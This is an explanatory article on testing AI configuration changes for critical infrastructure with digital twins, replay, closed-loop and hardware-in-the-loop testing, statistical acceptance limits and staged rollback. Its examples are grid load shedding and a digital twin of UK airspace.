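# Digital twins and staged rollback for testing AI changes before they reach live critical systems

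## What is being changed, and what is a digital twin?

A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular real system that uses data from that system to stay up to date and can predict how it will behave. Engineers build twins of wind turbines, factories and power grids, partly to test changes before making them on the real equipment. Such testing has become more urgent as AI has entered cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on physical equipment. An AI component of such a system is a trained model or AI agent, plus the settings and data files it reads. Its owners can change it far more often than they replace the turbines or power lines around it.

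Load shedding on a power grid is one example. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency falls. Under-frequency load shedding then automatically disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) describes the usual scheme as having several stages, each with a frequency threshold and an amount of load to disconnect. Conventional schemes fix the amounts in advance, whereas adaptive schemes, according to *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025), adjust their settings in near real time. Some adaptive schemes calculate these settings using a model that predicts the grid's frequency.

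Suppose a utility runs a scheme of this predictive kind. The model reads the grid's frequency, forecasts how far it would fall after the loss of a generator, and sets how much each stage would disconnect. Because the readings are noisy, the model ignores deviations below a certain size. An engineer who wants steadier forecasts raises that cut-off from 0.05 Hz to 0.25 Hz, and on an ordinary day the change seems to have no effect. But a 60 Hz grid typically stays between 59.8 and 60.2 Hz, and *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), warns that a model must recognise a drop of 0.2 Hz as a major event and not as noise. With the new cut-off, the model ignores that drop and underestimates how far the frequency will fall, so the stages disconnect too little and the frequency keeps falling. A cut-off set too low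 could make the scheme treat ordinary fluctuations as an emergency and disconnect customers unnecessarily.

The example is invented, but software without any AI has already caused problems in load shedding. On 8 February 2017, with Adelaide at 42 °C, Australia's market operator underestimated demand and later ordered 100 MW of load shedding in South Australia. A system error at the distribution company increased this to about 300 MW, according to the AER, the country's energy regulator. In New Zealand on 9 August 2021, the system operator used a 14-year-old decision-support tool to share out disconnections across the country. The tool had previously been used only in local events and staff training, which had not revealed how it would behave at national scale. The Electricity Authority's *Immediate assurance review of the 9 August 2021 demand management event* (2021) found that the tool had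 miscalculated distributors' limits, so that some had to disconnect large numbers of customers while others received limits above their existing load.

### Kinds of configuration change

A configuration change is anything that alters how an AI component behaves in service, whether or not it touches the program code. The engineer in the example changed a threshold, a value at which the software starts to treat a reading differently. Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers it has learned from data, and may change all of them at once. An engineer can also change the input features, the measurements that the model reads, by adding a weather station, dropping a faulty sensor or replacing the file that lists the features. An oversized feature file led to the outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. If the component is a language model, its owners can reword its instructions.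 They can also widen or narrow an agent's permissions, which determine what it may read or command, and change the limits on its output, such as the most load that any one stage may disconnect.

Some of these edits are a single character long but can still have large effects. A reviewer cannot judge the effect from the configuration file alone, because it depends on the live data. Suppose a model gives each reading a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm above a threshold τ. If the threshold moves by a small amount δ, the share of decisions that change is roughly p(τ) × δ, where p(τ) is the density of scores near the threshold. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 changes 1% of decisions. When 40% of scores lie between those two values, the same edit changes 40% of decisions.

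Feedback adds to the difficulty, because a controller that acts on a physical process also changes the measurements it will read next. In the simplest case, the controller measures the error e, the gap between the desired and actual values, and applies a correction of k times e. If the process responds with strength g, the next error is (1 − kg)e. The error shrinks toward zero if kg is between 0 and 2, and grows without limit if kg exceeds 2. With g equal to 1, k = 1.9 leaves about 35% of the original error after ten steps, while k = 2.1 multiplies it by about 2.6. An engineer can look up k in the configuration, but g depends on the plant and may shift with load, weather and whatever else is running, so finding out what a new k will do requires either the plant itself or a good model of it.

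Real AI components are less transparent than this. A reviewer cannot make sense of new weights by comparing them with the old ones, and Stewart and colleagues caution that a model that has learned a physical relationship from data will not necessarily respect it every time. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) points out, so the same request can produce different answers and one successful trial of a reworded instruction proves little. However, the concern about small edits to language models in industrial control is based mainly on how the models work, because documented accidents are hard to find.

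### Where AI sits in operational technology

How much harm a bad change can do depends on where the component sits. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue Model, a hierarchy that runs from sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies wrote guidance in December 2025 that gives examples of AI at each level. The last column below is an inference from those examples.

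| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Neither |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state | Can act |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process or line | Early signs of equipment faults | Alerts operators |
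| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Advises |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow and data analysis | Mostly advises |

Predictive models are the main type of AI at levels 0 to 3, while language models belong mostly to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA includes potential uses as well as established ones, so the table shows where AI fits but gives little indication of how common it is.

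Most of the AI that operators describe in power grid control rooms is advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations. Stewart and colleagues report that California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports. They say utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, but they also describe software that takes action. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to predict transformer failures and reroute power automatically, and the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages. In wildfire-prone regions, a model that detects a high fire risk near a power line can trigger the line's disconnection.

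A tool that only advises staff can still contribute to harm. New Zealand's tool only produced figures for staff to issue, but customers still lost power because people tend to follow the figures they have in an emergency. CISA's advice that operators limit active control by AI without a human in the loop is sensible, but advisory components still need testing.

The risk of a change also depends on how many devices receive it. The meter company Itron is adding AI processors to a platform with more than 13 million endpoints, and possible uses include local load forecasting and voltage optimisation. A wrong setting in one substation causes a local fault, but the same setting across a large fleet of meters could make them all respond in the same way at the same moment. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operational risks of AI.

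### What counts as a digital twin

The idea of a digital twin goes back to the simulators that NASA ran for the Apollo programme, which were fed with data from the spacecraft, and a NASA roadmap formally defined the term in 2010. Liu and David (2026) recount this history in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*. Under their strict definition, a twin must reflect a system in real time, be sufficiently realistic, and be able to control the system. The definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 30173:2023, as quoted in *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (2026), is looser. It requires data connections that let the physical and digital states converge at an appropriate rate, but it does not require control.

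Much of the disagreement is about which way data flows. In the usual classification, a digital model has no automatic exchange of data with the real object, a digital shadow receives data from it, and a digital twin also sends back data that changes the object. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the first two with a car, where a design drawing is a digital model and the dashboard that displays speed and mileage is a digital shadow. In practice, Liu and David concede, people often call shadows twins. *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* calls the classification simplistic and notes that the term "digital shadow" has not caught on. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), which concerns large computing workflows,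 says that cybersecurity makes it highly unlikely that a twin would control its system at all, so it models a shadow but keeps the word "twin".

For testing a configuration change, the broader usage is the better one. A return path to the plant adds nothing to the test and could do harm, since a trial that can open real breakers is no longer a trial. What the twin does need is the ability to run forward and predict. A car dashboard has a live feed and no such ability, which is why it would be useless for this purpose. (Shadow running, despite the name, is something else again: engineers feed live data to a new version of an AI component and record its outputs without acting on them.)

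An ordinary simulation can make predictions, but it is not tied to a particular existing system. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines a simulation as an imitation of a system that could exist in the real world, so a planner can simulate a grid that nobody has built. A digital twin follows a grid that does exist and can start its predictions from that grid's current state. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025), a survey of 22 studies, describes the simulator as one part of the twin. The twin can get fresh data from the physical system when the simulator's information is out of date.

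On a plain test bench, a technician feeds a prepared signal to a real protective relay and checks that it trips, but the bench does not track any particular substation and cannot show what happens to the rest of the grid afterwards. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers or devices to a simulated process. Liu and David argue in their chapter on grids that this can reveal rare cases that a purely software model may miss.

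### The parts of a twin

A twin for the load-shedding example would need four main parts, starting with a data feed. Stewart and colleagues explain that some instruments on a grid deliver 30 readings a second, while the ordinary supervisory system delivers one every four seconds and weather stations one every five minutes. Software has to align these readings in time to describe a single state of the grid. The feed also has to distinguish real disturbances from sensor faults. A dip in frequency and voltage across the whole system is probably real, while a dip at one sensor may be a bad reading.

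The process model then calculates what the physical system does next, such as how generators, lines and loads respond when a power station drops out. Copies of the control software run alongside it, because automatic devices determine much of a grid's behaviour in an emergency. Liu and David describe the twin of a relay as containing all the protection functions and algorithms of the physical device. When testing a configuration change, engineers should also give those copies the software versions and settings now in the field, or the test will simulate an outdated grid.

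The last part is the interface for the AI component. The component uses it to receive the twin's simulated measurements, in the format used in live service, and to send commands to simulated breakers. The interface should also reproduce delays. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a model that should adjust a battery within one second but whose data take five seconds to arrive. Testing would not reveal this fault if the twin delivered every reading instantly.

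The quality of the result depends on the twin's fidelity, meaning how completely and realistically it represents the features of the real system that matter for the intended use. Liu and David stress that the model inside a twin captures only essential properties and holds only under a limited set of conditions. Someone has to decide beforehand which properties are essential. In the example, a twin that smoothed out small frequency changes would hide the fault the engineer had introduced.

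### Gartner's prediction and the meaning of "full-scale"

The best-known recent call for such testing comes from the research and advisory company Gartner (2026), which predicted in a press release of 12 February that by 2028 misconfigured AI in cyber-physical systems will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Gartner gave the example of a predictive model that wrongly classifies demand as instability and triggers needless load shedding across whole regions. It recommended that chief information security officers provide a "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use; build a full-scale digital twin in which to test updates and configuration changes before deployment; and require real-time monitoring, with mechanisms to roll back changes made to AI. As part of the third recommendation, Gartner also called for national AI incident response teams.

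The press release gives no supporting data. It contains no count of past incidents, no explanation of how Gartner arrived at 2028, and no example of a twin or rollback stopping a bad change. Gartner also sells research to the officers it is addressing. The arithmetic of thresholds and feedback suggests that the mechanism Gartner describes is plausible, but the prediction is an analyst's judgement and the recommendations need evidence from elsewhere.

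Gartner does not define "full-scale" either. A reasonable reading is that the twin should cover everything through which the effects of a change could travel, including communication links, neighbouring companies and the people in the control room. A twin cannot reproduce interactions with anything it leaves out, so this coverage matters most for emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions within a whole system and is not apparent when engineers test the parts one at a time.

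Most twins appear to cover much less. Many of the power-sector examples that Liu and David collect are twins of single assets, such as a wind turbine or a 110 kV transformer, although they also cite a twin of a working smart grid in Kropa, Slovenia. One obstacle is getting the data. CISA mentions proprietary protocols and the separation of plant networks from office networks, and utilities often keep equipment records, outage histories and weather data in different databases. Joining small twins into a large one is also difficult, because practitioners seldom implement the part of the manufacturing standard ISO 23247 that deals with interoperability. The grid also keeps changing as customers add and remove solar panels and batteries.

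Divided ownership may be the hardest obstacle. In South Australia, the order to shed 100 MW passed from the market operator to the transmission company and then to the distribution company, where the error occurred. A perfect twin of the market operator's systems would not have contained that error. In New Zealand, the system operator had little view of what distributors were doing or planning during the emergency, so it could hardly have modelled their actions.

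A partial twin can still rule out a bad change with little effort, but it tests changes only against the part of the world it models. Stewart and colleagues therefore recommend following the twin with gradual field trials. The component would first run in shadow alongside human decisions for some months. Operators would then approve each recommendation by hand, and automatic control would begin only after the component had met a clear criterion, such as 99% of its recommendations proving correct. For load shedding, that figure would need careful interpretation, because several months may pass without a real emergency.

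The change then enters service through a staged release, in steps from a small part of the system to the whole, with a check at each step. The first part to receive it is called the canary. Monitoring continues throughout, and if it reveals a problem, a rollback returns the component to its last known good configuration, the most recent version that worked in service. A rollback may come too late, or the older version may fail under the same conditions, so operators also need a fallback control, which is a simpler, trusted controller or a manual procedure that takes over when the AI component leaves its safe limits. The utility in the example could fall back on the conventional scheme, with its fixed thresholds and amounts.

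## How is a change tested in a digital twin, step by step?

Engineers test a configuration change by running the old and new versions of an AI component in the twin under the same conditions and comparing the results. CISA recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing, where a low-fidelity set-up allows quick repetition, then moving to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, and finally to the live system. A new version that cannot read earlier data will therefore fail within minutes, before engineers arrange laboratory tests.

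### Recording the versions and synchronising the twin

Before any test, the engineers write down what they are comparing. For the load-shedding model, they record the weights, the cut-off, the input features, the limits on the output and the version of the surrounding software, both for the model in service and for the candidate that may replace it. If the candidate has a new cut-off but also runs on a newer software library, the library may be what changes the results.

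The record must be longer for a language model, because the same model can behave differently on different servers. A model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its answers, and at zero the model should in principle always pick the most probable next word. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted recorded runs of AI agents partway through, with the same model at temperature zero, to check whether the agents repeated their recorded actions. One model departed from its recording in at least 90% of restarts, and another in about half. The two models differed in size and in the compressed number format that the server used for their weights. The record should therefore include the serving set-up, and engineers should repeat each trial instead of relying on a fixed seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator.

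Next, the engineers match the twin to the live system. They load the current network layout, demand, generator output and protection settings, and check that the frequencies and voltages the twin calculates agree with recent measurements. If the values disagree, they correct the model before going on, because any errors left in the twin will carry over into every later result. They then save this state so that both versions can start from it. They need saved states from many different days, since a change that is harmless on a windy night may cause trouble on a hot afternoon.

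### Replaying stored data

In a replay, engineers feed the candidate measurements recorded earlier by the live system and compare its outputs with the old version's. This is quick, and the data contain the noise and gaps of real service. Replay catches a candidate that crashes on a missing value, produces impossible numbers or raises ten times as many alarms as before. If a component's outputs don't affect its later inputs, as with a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand, replay may be most of the testing it needs.

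Replay misleads when the component's actions would have changed the data. Suppose the utility replays a day when a generator failed and the old version disconnected enough load for the frequency to recover. The candidate with the 0.25 Hz cut-off would have disconnected too little, but the frequency in the recording recovers anyway because the data already reflect the old version's disconnections. Replay shows that the two versions chose different amounts, but it cannot show that the candidate's amount would have been too small for the frequency to recover.

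Replaying recorded data can completely hide a fault. The controller from the earlier feedback example applies a correction of k times the error to a process of strength 1. With k = 0.5, the live system records errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If an engineer replays that record with k = 2.1, the corrections are 2.1, 1.05, 0.53 and 0.26, which die away as a stable controller's would. In a closed loop, the errors would be 1, −1.1, 1.21 and −1.33, and they would keep growing.

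Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured this distortion in tests of self-driving software. They rebuilt real drives as simulations and ran four driving programs through 656 pairs of episodes. In one episode of each pair, the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and in the other they could brake for the test car. Collisions that were not the test car's fault occurred in 195 episodes under replay and in 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of these were rear-end collisions, in which recorded vehicles kept going and hit a car that had left the recorded path. Collisions that were the test car's fault occurred in 113 episodes under replay and 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance. The ranking of the four programs stayed the same, so replay mainly distorted the frequency and causes of crashes. The reactive traffic is itself a model that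 has not been tested against real driving.

For AI agents, the recording can become useless almost at once. Gonuguntla stopped recorded runs of software-repair agents at chosen points, rebuilt the environment and let a different model continue. When the switch came early, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps matched what the agent now did. When the unchanged model was restarted instead, 27% to 74% matched, which shows how much of the divergence was noise rather than an effect of changing the model. Gonuguntla also used the recordings to predict the outcomes of the switches, and the predictions were wrong in all five cases where a success was predicted or occurred. Because there were only five such cases and the two small models solved at most 3% of the tasks, the evidence about final outcomes is much weaker than the evidence about diverging steps.

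Stored data can sometimes show what would have happened under a different action. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) gives two conditions for this. The record must contain everything that influenced both the past actions and their results, and it must include enough variety of actions. Load-shedding records are likely to fail both conditions. Operators may have acted on a telephone call that was never logged, and if a scheme always disconnected 100 MW, there is no data on what disconnecting 60 MW would have done.

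Disagreement with the record is also weak evidence against a candidate, which may differ from the old version because it is better. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that scores based on recordings often penalise valid alternatives.

### Closing the loop

In a closed-loop test, the AI component's commands change the simulated grid, and the twin calculates the next measurements from the grid's new state. With the 0.25 Hz cut-off, the simulated frequency would keep falling after the generator failed, making the fault obvious.

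These runs have to be long enough for small errors to accumulate. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) suggests that deviations too small to matter in a four-second test can grow into serious failures over a route of several minutes, for example after a car misses a green light. A load-shedding test should likewise continue past the first disconnection until the frequency has settled and customers have power again.

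The twin has to reproduce computing time as well as late data. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators pause the physical process while the controller computes, so every command appears to take effect immediately. A real grid keeps changing during that time. Engineers can fix this by measuring the full delay from sensor to actuator on the real equipment, along with how much it varies, and building both into the simulation. Otherwise, a larger and slower model could do better than its predecessor in the twin but worse in service.

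### Adding faults and extreme conditions

Engineers learn little about a scheme that acts only in emergencies by simulating ordinary days, so they add failed sensors, frozen readings, late messages and extreme demand, and combine them with the loss of a generator. They cannot try every combination. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and each fault can also vary in size and timing.

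The choice of faults can determine a test's result. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an agent that relieves overloaded power lines on a simulated 14-node grid. They averaged the results over 35 episodes, each up to 28 days long (8,064 five-minute steps). Their test programs altered only the readings the agent received, not the grid itself. One program corrupted readings at random, sometimes replacing a value with zero, and each fault lasted half an hour on average. The agent's total reward and its time before a grid failure mostly stayed above 90% of normal, although it took more actions to earn the same reward. A second program had learned by trial and error which readings to corrupt and when, and it reduced total reward, survival time and reward per action to below 30% of normal.

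An engineer who had tested this agent only with random faults would have judged it robust. The learned attacks are a harsher test than ordinary equipment failure, but they revealed weaknesses that random faults had rarely triggered and that a real fault could also trigger. The small grid is a standard research model, not a twin of a working network, so the percentages are more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating any utility's risk.

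### Connecting real hardware

The candidate then runs with real equipment connected to the simulation. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) distinguishes two arrangements. Controller hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real controller to the simulator through low-voltage signals of up to 10 volts. Power hardware-in-the-loop testing uses amplifiers so that a device such as an inverter can exchange real power with the simulator. A load-shedding model would normally need only the controller version, with the actual relay or control computer on the bench.

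This step tests the finished program on its own machine and at its real speed. *Analyzing standardization needs for CHIL-based testing of power systems and components* (2018) describes such a test of a controller that keeps voltages within limits on a medium-voltage network. The developers had worked out the algorithm offline, but offline simulation could not validate the C++ program that would run in service. They connected the controller to a real-time simulator and ran it in a 7.5-second cycle, which let them study coding errors and the effects of delays.

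A more realistic simulator can also reveal that a model relies on peculiarities of the simpler one it was trained on. In *SafePowerGraph-HIL*, Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on data from a software model of a nine-node grid, then tested it on data from a real-time simulator of the same grid, sent through an industrial control link. Its error on voltages and angles rose from 0.00062 to 2.058. Further training on 500 sets of data from the new simulator reduced that error by only 13%, although it reduced the error on another part of the task by 75%. The study did not test a physical controller, and all the data came from simulations, so the increase measures the gap between two models of a grid. It is still a reason not to approve a model based on tests in the simulator that supplied its training data.

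### Acceptance limits and paired comparison

The results mean little unless the engineers have decided beforehand what counts as a pass. For load shedding, they might limit how often the scheme disconnects customers unnecessarily, how far the frequency falls and how long the model takes to respond. These limits depend on what harm the utility is willing to risk, so they cannot come from the simulator. Tjhay and colleagues leave setting their limits to future work with the decision-maker.

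A limit should apply to the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the results, because even a very short test can produce zero failures. In an example from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI in closed loops, a test of 20 components produced no false detections. The 95% upper bound on the false-detection rate was 13.9%, so the test passed with the preset tolerance of 20%. It would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

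To see whether a change has made things worse, engineers run the old and new versions through the same scenarios. With different scenarios, the new version might do worse simply because it got more storms. Using the same random seeds also gives both versions the same simulated weather, demand and sensor noise, but each source of randomness should have its own stream of random numbers. If they all share one stream, a single extra command from the new version could shift every later draw, and the two versions would no longer get the same weather.

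Engineers also benefit from running the old version more than once and comparing the results. When Li and colleagues repeated runs with nothing changed, 5% to 6% of episodes switched between collision and no collision. Without this check, engineers may blame a new setting for differences that the simulator produces on its own.

In an invented example, the utility has rejected the 0.25 Hz cut-off and is considering lowering the existing one from 0.05 to 0.03 Hz. It runs both settings through 2,000 scenarios in which no load shedding should occur. The old setting causes shedding in 4 of them, and the new setting causes it in 11, including 2 of those 4.

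| | New setting: no shedding | New setting: unwanted shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Old setting: no shedding | 1,987 | 9 |
| Old setting: unwanted shedding | 2 | 2 |

The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 11 scenarios in which the settings disagree. If the change made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Of the 2¹¹ possible outcomes, 1 + 11 + 55 have at most 2 disagreements in a given direction, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹, or about 0.065. This is above the common threshold of 0.05, so the result is inconclusive even though unwanted load shedding nearly tripled.

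Another version of the test would give the opposite result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too conservative and recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split. For 9 against 2 it gives about 0.039, below the 0.05 standard. They make a good case, since the mid-p test never exceeded its nominal 5% rate of false alarms in the 9,595 situations they examined. But a team that chooses between the tests after seeing the results can pick the answer it prefers, so it should choose the test beforehand, when it sets the limits.

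An inconclusive result should not count as a pass either. The observed increase is 0.35 percentage points, and by the usual approximation the data are compatible with an increase of almost 0.7 points. If the utility had set a limit of 0.1 points, the candidate would not have met it, whatever its p-value. More scenarios would help: if the same proportions had appeared in 4,000 scenarios, with 18 disagreements against 4, the exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.004.

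### What a clean run proves

Many tests of a mature system produce no failures. If a component fails in a fraction p of situations, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a component that fails once in 1,000 situations, a test of 1,000 scenarios has a 37% chance of producing no failures.

Engineers find the highest failure rate, p, that is still plausible after n trials without a failure by setting the probability of that result, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p. The answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*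 recommends it for samples of more than 30 people and warns that seeing no side effects does not show that a treatment has none.

Even 3,000 clean runs still allow a failure rate of one in 1,000 situations. If the load-shedding model recalculated its settings every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, that failure rate would mean roughly 100 wrong settings a year. Shorter tests provide very little evidence about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers whether 520 trials without a failure can show if a system fails once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000. That result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher failure rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.

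The bound also assumes that the scenarios are independent. An engineer can make 3,000 scenarios from 30 recorded days by adding 100 patterns of sensor noise to each day. If the outcome depends mainly on the day, the test contains closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. Repeated tuning on the same scenarios also weakens the evidence, because a candidate may pass by fitting those particular cases, so engineers should keep a fresh set for the final test.

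Most importantly, scenarios must occur in the same proportions in the test as in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes assigning probabilities to the conditions a system will meet and drawing test cases according to those probabilities. By its formula, measuring a failure rate of about 1 in 2,000 to within 1 in 2,000 either way, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 7,700 randomly chosen scenarios. Estimating the probabilities is the hard part. A utility may have years of electricity demand data but records of only a handful of major generator failures, and none of next year's mix of batteries and solar panels.

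### Searching for rare failures

Drawing scenarios at random wastes most of the computing time on cases that don't fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims for a more directed test: to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate the probability of failure. In each case, a program varies the disturbances, such as sensor errors or the behaviour of other vehicles. A search for failures can score each run by how close it came to failing. For load shedding, the score could be the lowest frequency reached, and the program would keep adjusting the disturbances that lowered it.

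Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a commercial self-driving truck system. In their simulated scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Two search methods, after 1,000 training runs each, caused collisions in 94.6% and 3.1% of 300 runs. These results do not conflict, since 2,000 runs without a collision still allow a failure rate of up to 0.15%. Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash in service, because the searches deliberately looked for failures.

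The method with the higher score learned by trial and error to cause collisions, but it was not clearly better, because it tended to find variations on a single pattern and relied on much less likely sensor errors. The other method trained a generative model on the most dangerous error patterns found so far, and its failures were more varied and about as likely as ordinary random noise. The researchers classed four of its nine collisions as physically unavoidable and five as faults of the driving software. Both methods depend on an assumed model of sensor errors, and the researchers did not test whether the failures would occur on a real truck.

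For a configuration change, failures found in this way make good permanent test cases for later versions. To compare the old and new versions on these cases, engineers should search for failures in both, because scenarios found by targeting only the new version are biased against it.

A search that finds no problem can be strong evidence of safety if it would probably have found a problem that existed. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single clean result then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean random trials to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. A procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence. A utility could test its own search by planting known faults, such as the 0.25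 Hz cut-off, and counting how many the search finds.

Importance sampling uses directed testing to estimate a failure rate. Engineers test dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in service, then weight each result by the scenario's probability in service divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a sensor fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 situations. The engineers include it in half of 1,000 runs, and 50 of those 500 runs fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate of such failures is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Random testing would need about 100,000 runs to produce one.

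That estimate depends on the assumed frequency of the fault. If the fault actually occurs in 1 of every 1,000 situations, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also covers only failures that involve this fault. Even if none of the other 500 runs failed, the failure rate in ordinary conditions could still be as high as 0.6%, 600 times the estimate.

The method can also go wrong when the test rarely or never draws a kind of failure that matters in service. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, explains that when only a few examples appear, they receive enormous weights and make the estimate unstable. If none appear, the estimate may look stable but be too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this on a mathematical problem with three separate failure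 regions, where one method missed the third and gave a biased result. The researchers could detect the error because they had the answer from 100 million random samples. At one second per scenario, a single copy of a utility's twin would need more than three years to make the same check.

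## What has the digital twin of UK airspace shown about testing AI controllers?

Project Bluebird is a research partnership between NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers have built a digital twin of part of UK airspace and developed AI agents that direct simulated aircraft in it. Instructors from NATS's training college graded two of these agents by the standard they apply to trainee controllers. After one agent failed, its developers revised it and had it assessed again, so the project is a published example of testing a change to an AI component in a digital twin.

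Air traffic controllers tell pilots what heading, height and speed to fly. In the airspace concerned, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Existing software predicts flight paths and warns of possible conflicts, but Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in service makes the controller's decisions.

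### How the twin works

The twin models the airspace of the London Area Control Centre between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, which NATS divides into 32 basic sectors. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin's data, which cover more than 20 million flights since 2016 and include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather. A live feed can supply current traffic.

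A user chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control, and aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded movements. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin stops following the recording and calculates how the aircraft responds to the agent's instructions, then keeps calculating its path until it leaves the airspace. The agent works in a closed loop, with realistic traffic arriving at the edges of its sector. But the neighbouring sectors cannot react. If the agent falls behind, controllers in a real neighbouring sector might slow the next arrivals, but the recorded aircraft keep coming. Li and colleagues found that similarly unresponsive traffic distorted crash counts in driving simulations. Bluebird's users can avoid the problem by having human controllers run the adjacent sectors, though this takes up those controllers' time.

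The twin also has to reproduce uncertainty. Two aircraft of the same type can respond differently to the same instruction, because their weights, airline procedures and pilots differ. The industry's standard model, Eurocontrol's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), predicts a single path. It calculates the rate of climb or descent from an energy balance, which in simplified form is

rate of climb = f × (thrust − drag) × airspeed / weight,

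where f is the share of the available energy that goes into gaining height and not speed. A negative result is a descent.

Bluebird's model keeps this equation but learns some of its inputs from past flights. For a descent, it writes the drag at height h as D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …, where μ is the average curve for that type of aircraft, each φ is a typical way flights differ from the average, and each α sets the size of that difference. The model treats airspeed the same way. Drawing new values of α for each simulated flight gives a range of plausible descents that all obey the energy equation, and setting every α to zero gives a single best prediction. The twin can also hide the wind that moves the aircraft and show the agent only a forecast. Pepper and colleagues warn that without this variation, an agent may learn the exact paths in the simulator and do badly with real traffic.

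### How accurate the twin is

Pepper and colleagues tested the single best prediction against a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s in July 2019. The 737-800 is the most common aircraft in the airspace, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. The average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0 for BADA, and the average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009.

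These are large improvements, but an aircraft whose descent rate is wrong by 566 feet per minute will be more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height after two minutes. An agent that relies only on the best prediction could misjudge whether two aircraft will stay apart. The comparison may also overstate the new model's advantage. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) says the model's training data come from July to September 2019, a period that includes the test week. BADA is not tuned to London's airspace.

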